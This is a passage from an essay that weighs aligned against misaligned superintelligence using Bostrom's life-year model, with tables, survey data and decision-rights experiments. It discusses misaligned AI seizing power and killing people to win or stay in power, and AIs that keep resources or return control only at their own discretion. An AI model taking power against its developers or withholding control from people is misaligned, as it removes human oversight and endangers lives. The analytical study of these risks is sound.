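| Control, under misaligned AI only; purpose, under both | 0.9 | 0.4 | 700 | 980 |
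| Control, under misaligned AI only; purpose, under aligned AI only | 0.9 | 0.5 | 560 | 910 |

If everyone is certain to survive, losing purpose in both futures leaves the gain from alignment at 700 years because the loss cancels out, but losing control in both eliminates the gain. Redundancy therefore narrows the gap between the two futures only if it also takes away people's control, or if the loss of purpose happens only under aligned AI.

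It is generous to assume that everyone would survive. Redwood Research's notes guess that a takeover would kill about half of the people then alive, so s = 0.5. The notes expect the takeover itself to kill about a quarter of people even if the AIs' later industrial expansion did not wipe people out, because killing people might help the AIs win or stay in power. With s at 0.5, alignment is worth 350 years to each person even if aligned AI also ends human control. People who say that the two futures are much the same are comparing the lives of survivors, but nobody deciding now can be sure of surviving.

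These figures also affect how long it is worth waiting for better alignment. Suppose the chance of misalignment is 50% today and aligned AI would leave people in control, as in the first row of the table. In Bostrom's model, about 2.5% of people die during each year of delay. If misaligned AI would kill everyone, a year's delay benefits people now alive if research cuts the chance of misalignment by slightly more than one percentage point. If misaligned AI would spare everyone but leave them with lives half as good as under aligned AI, research has to cut the chance by nearly four points. If people would certainly survive but lose control under either kind of AI, no amount of progress on alignment would justify even a year's delay.

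*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, also argues that alignment work clearly benefits people now alive, because AIs that share human preferences would probably improve their lives, whereas a pause makes them wait for those improvements. The benefit of alignment work is clear if misaligned AI would kill people or treat them badly, but much less clear if it would look after them as well as aligned AI would.

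### Who still has something to do

In the table's last row, misaligned AI is better than aligned AI in one respect, because people's effort becomes redundant only if AI will do what they ask. A misaligned AI might leave people a continent, stop them from building anything that could threaten it, and otherwise ignore them. A farmer there would still have an instrumental reason to weed her corn, since she would eat badly if she didn't and no machine would help if she asked.

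But she would have no superintelligent doctor either. The figure of 560 assumes she lives for 1,400 years. If human medicine stayed as it is now, she would live for about 40 years, and aligned AI would be worth (1,400 × 0.9) − (40 × 0.5) = 1,240 years more to her. To give her both a long life and work that needs doing, the AI would have to cure ageing and leave most other problems alone.

An AI might deliberately leave people some problems to solve. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that superintelligent AIs may well keep people alive and give them an excellent quality of life but almost none of the universe's resources. Such AIs would have no use for people, and so no reason to mistreat them for gain, as farmers do with factory-farmed animals. The essay suggests that if these AIs looked after people as well as possible, they would avoid solving too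 many of the problems that give people a meaningful challenge. A farmer whose AI left the weeding to her for that reason would be in the same position as Sisyphus after Athena sent Heracles away.

People who control an aligned AI can make the same arrangement. A town could ask it to keep everyone healthy and leave them to grow their own food, put up their own buildings and teach in their own school. People could ask it to leave them almost anything that an indifferent AI would leave them to do out of neglect. They can therefore have whatever purpose the survivors of a takeover would have, while keeping control, which the survivors could not choose to have.

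This reply has limits. The townspeople know they could ask the AI for bread at any time, so if they go hungry in a bad winter, they do so by choice. They could tell the AI to refuse them even if they begged, which would make their work as necessary as the farmer's, but they would give up some control. They also could not ethically reserve every task for humans. If the town reserved medicine for human doctors, a child might die of something the AI could have cured, just so that the doctors had work. The jobs in which people feel most needed are often the ones where a mistake hurts somebody else, which makes them the hardest to keep for humans, so part of the 0.1 might be lost permanently.

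Some evidence suggests that people would want to reserve some tasks for themselves. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults, all of whom had used AI, about 45 tasks ranging from booking travel to getting emotional support. Respondents who worried that automating a task would make it less fulfilling wanted less of it automated. In their written answers, people often wanted AI to do much of the work while they stayed involved or had the final say. But they also wanted more automation where they expected it to save them money, so they might often choose savings over fulfilment.

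### Handing control over and having it taken

If people lose control in both futures, as in the table's second row, and everyone survives, the formula gives the futures equal value. This is because it includes only quality, survival and length, not how people lost control.

In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them, and he orders the men to pull the ropes tighter if he begs for release. A sailor tied to a mast by pirates would be just as unable to move, but only Odysseus is carrying out his own plan.

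Similarly, if people deliberately gave an aligned AI power that they could not take back, the world would still be heading where they had wanted. Under a misaligned AI that had seized power, their comfort would be a minor part of a plan that was not theirs. This difference would probably fade with time. A person with 1,400 years ahead of her would have to live by the aims she had at the handover, like someone today bound by what she wanted in the year 626. Anyone born after the handover would have had no part in it.

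Odysseus also gave the order himself, whereas only a few people would be in a position to order a handover to AI. Häggström argues that requiring consent from everyone on Earth would amount to a ban on superintelligence, which even he finds somewhat excessive. But he thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anybody builds it, and he complains that Bostrom doesn't discuss consent in his paper. The omission is a problem for the surgery analogy, since surgeons need consent even when the operation is plainly in the patient's interest.

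By Häggström's standard, a company that launched an aligned superintelligence on its own authority would have delegated only its own control. Everyone else would have had theirs taken, just as in a takeover by misaligned AI. Consent is therefore a reason to prefer aligned AI only if people have been asked. It is still possible to ask them, whereas an AI that seizes power against its developers' wishes will have done so without anyone's consent.

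Odysseus gives up control only temporarily, because his crew will untie him once they have passed the island. If people could be sure that an aligned AI would return power whenever they asked, they would never have lost control, because they could still stop it at any time. The difficult case is an AI that would return power only if it judged that to be good for them. Sparrow would call these people unfree, but they would have a real chance of regaining control, because an AI that cared about them might come to agree that they should have it. Under a misaligned AI, they would have to hope that keeping its power stopped being useful to it.

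Resources may be harder to recover than authority. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* points out that a superintelligence could invent almost anything but could not make more matter. AIs that had claimed most of the roughly four billion galaxies within reach would have little reason to return them. People might live very well on their small share, but they could never grow into minds as powerful as the AIs in charge. Over the 1,400 years of Bostrom's model, this limit might hardly affect most people, though it would matter to anyone who hoped to live much longer or become much more than human.

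The futures also differ in how long people could count on good treatment. One commenter on the essay calls being spared by misaligned AIs a very fragile equilibrium, because people would die out if they mattered slightly less to the AIs and would get some share of power if they mattered slightly more. Another borrows an analogy that compares a superintelligence leaving Earth its sunlight to a billionaire giving away a couple of dollars, and points out that billionaires do not send each of us a couple of dollars. The essay's writer answers that humanity as a whole is harder to overlook than any one stranger, and that AIs able to keep their values stable could go on sparing people indefinitely.

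Small risks add up over such long lives. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that the AI stops keeping people alive. Together with the ordinary risk of 1 in 1,400, this cuts their average remaining life from 1,400 years to about 580. If the chance is 1 in 100, the average falls to 93. If people lost control under both kinds of AI but only the misaligned one carried the 1 in 1,000 risk, aligned AI would be worth about 410 more quality-adjusted years, even if the misaligned AI spared everybody at the start. An aligned AI could change too, but people's survival would be one of its main aims, so it would have to change a lot before they were in danger.

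For the same reason, people would probably live better under aligned AI. An AI that cares only slightly about them has reason to keep them alive in whatever way takes the fewest resources. An AI that shared their aims would also care whether they had rivers, privacy and their own languages. Setting qM equal to qA in the second row means assuming that a misaligned AI would happen to provide all of this too. This helps isolate the value of control, but it describes an unusually lucky takeover.

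### Against never building it

A loss that cancels out when comparing aligned with misaligned AI is still a reason not to build superintelligence, though a weak one on Bostrom's figures. If people suffered both losses under aligned AI, at the rates in the table, they would get 1,400 × 0.4 = 560 quality-adjusted years, compared with 40 without superintelligence. If superintelligence extended their lives only to 60 years, they would get 60 × 0.4 = 24, which is fewer than they would get without it.

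The case for accepting the loss therefore depends heavily on superintelligence being the only way to live that long. Bostrom acknowledges that if ordinary medicine greatly slowed ageing, people could reasonably wait much longer for safe AI. He thinks that even if people stopped dying, it could still be best to launch superintelligence eventually, if life afterwards was significantly better. A shared loss of control and purpose might make life worse, and people who already had long lives would then have no reason to launch it.

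All these calculations assume that people would trade control for extra years at some fixed rate. Bostrom cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month out of a year of life in exchange for excellent health. That suggests people will tolerate a lot to stay alive. But the patients were choosing between health and time, and someone who would accept poor health for an extra year might still refuse to live that year under an AI's control.

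### The price of deciding for oneself

Economists have tried to measure what people will pay to keep the right to make a decision. But a person may want to decide only because she expects a better result. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) designed an experiment to separate that motive from wanting to decide for its own sake.

One participant, the principal, began with the right to choose a project and how much effort to put into it. Effort cost money but made success more likely. The principal could let another participant, the agent, make both choices instead, and stated the minimum effort he would accept from the agent in return. At that minimum, keeping the decision and giving it up should have been worth the same to him.

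Each option amounted to a gamble with known odds and prizes. Later in the experiment, Bartling and colleagues offered the principals the same gambles with no decision attached and measured what guaranteed sum each was worth to them. On average, the gamble they had demanded for giving up the decision was worth about 17% more to them than the gamble they faced if they kept it. Principals who cared only about money would have valued the two equally. So the principals had been turning down better gambles to stay in charge, and the large majority placed some value on the decision for its own sake.

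If losing control took 17% off the quality of a whole life, the 700 years in the table's first row would fall to 1,400 × 0.17 = 238. This extrapolates very far from a laboratory experiment in which the principals gave up one choice to another person, for small stakes, and kept control of the rest of their lives. The harm from giving up all control permanently might be far more than proportionate, since a person who has handed over one decision can take comfort in still making all the others.

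A later experiment, reported in *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (Ferreira et al., 2024), tested whether participants in France and Japan wanted control out of a desire for independence from other people, power or self-reliance. People in both countries valued control for itself, and self-reliance was the only significant motive. If this holds outside the laboratory, a person who mainly wants to rely on herself may dislike depending on an obedient AI nearly as much as living under one she cannot command. The finding also suggests that control and purpose may be partly the same thing to the people who lose them.

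People also keep making decisions themselves when an AI would decide better. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people played three bargaining games in groups of three, trading coloured chips that each player valued differently. In one game an AI advised them on their moves, in another it commented on moves they proposed, and in the third they could let it play for them. The AI played better than people did, and groups made significantly more money only when they could delegate. Yet 44% of participants liked the adviser best and only 19% the delegate. Players who had an adviser often changed or ignored its suggestions, and the quality of their trades fell back towards what people manage unaided. They may have enjoyed deciding, or may not have believed that the AI was better.

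Opinion polls also leave unclear whether people value control for itself, because people who distrust a machine have good reason to overrule it either way. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, a survey of 5,154 adults in summer 2026, found that fewer than one in ten would let an unsupervised AI decide who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or earlier medical treatment. In Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* (2026), 79% of Americans said a human should always make the final decision to use lethal force, but 75% also said AI was not yet reliable enough for life-or-death military decisions without human oversight. YouGov (2026) found that only 23% trusted AI at least a fair amount to make ethical decisions.

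Quinnipiac University (2026) came closer to separating the two. Most respondents would want a human involved in reading their medical scans even if AI had been proved more accurate. Quinnipiac's analyst also attributed this to distrust, and a patient might reasonably think that two readings are safer than one. None of these polls included the cleaner question of whether people would hand over a decision to an AI that was certain to choose what they would have chosen.

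The reluctance is also not universal. In Rasmussen Reports' *(POLL) 41% of young voters say they’d give AI government power* (2025), 41% of likely voters aged 18 to 39 supported taking power from most human lawmakers and giving an advanced AI control over the majority of public policy, while 49% were opposed. According to The Christian Post's *Survey*, the poll covered 1,496 people and had a margin of error of three points, so the result is unlikely to be due to sampling error. But the question was about taking power from lawmakers, and a young voter who thinks Congress ignores her may not feel she would be giving up any control of her own.
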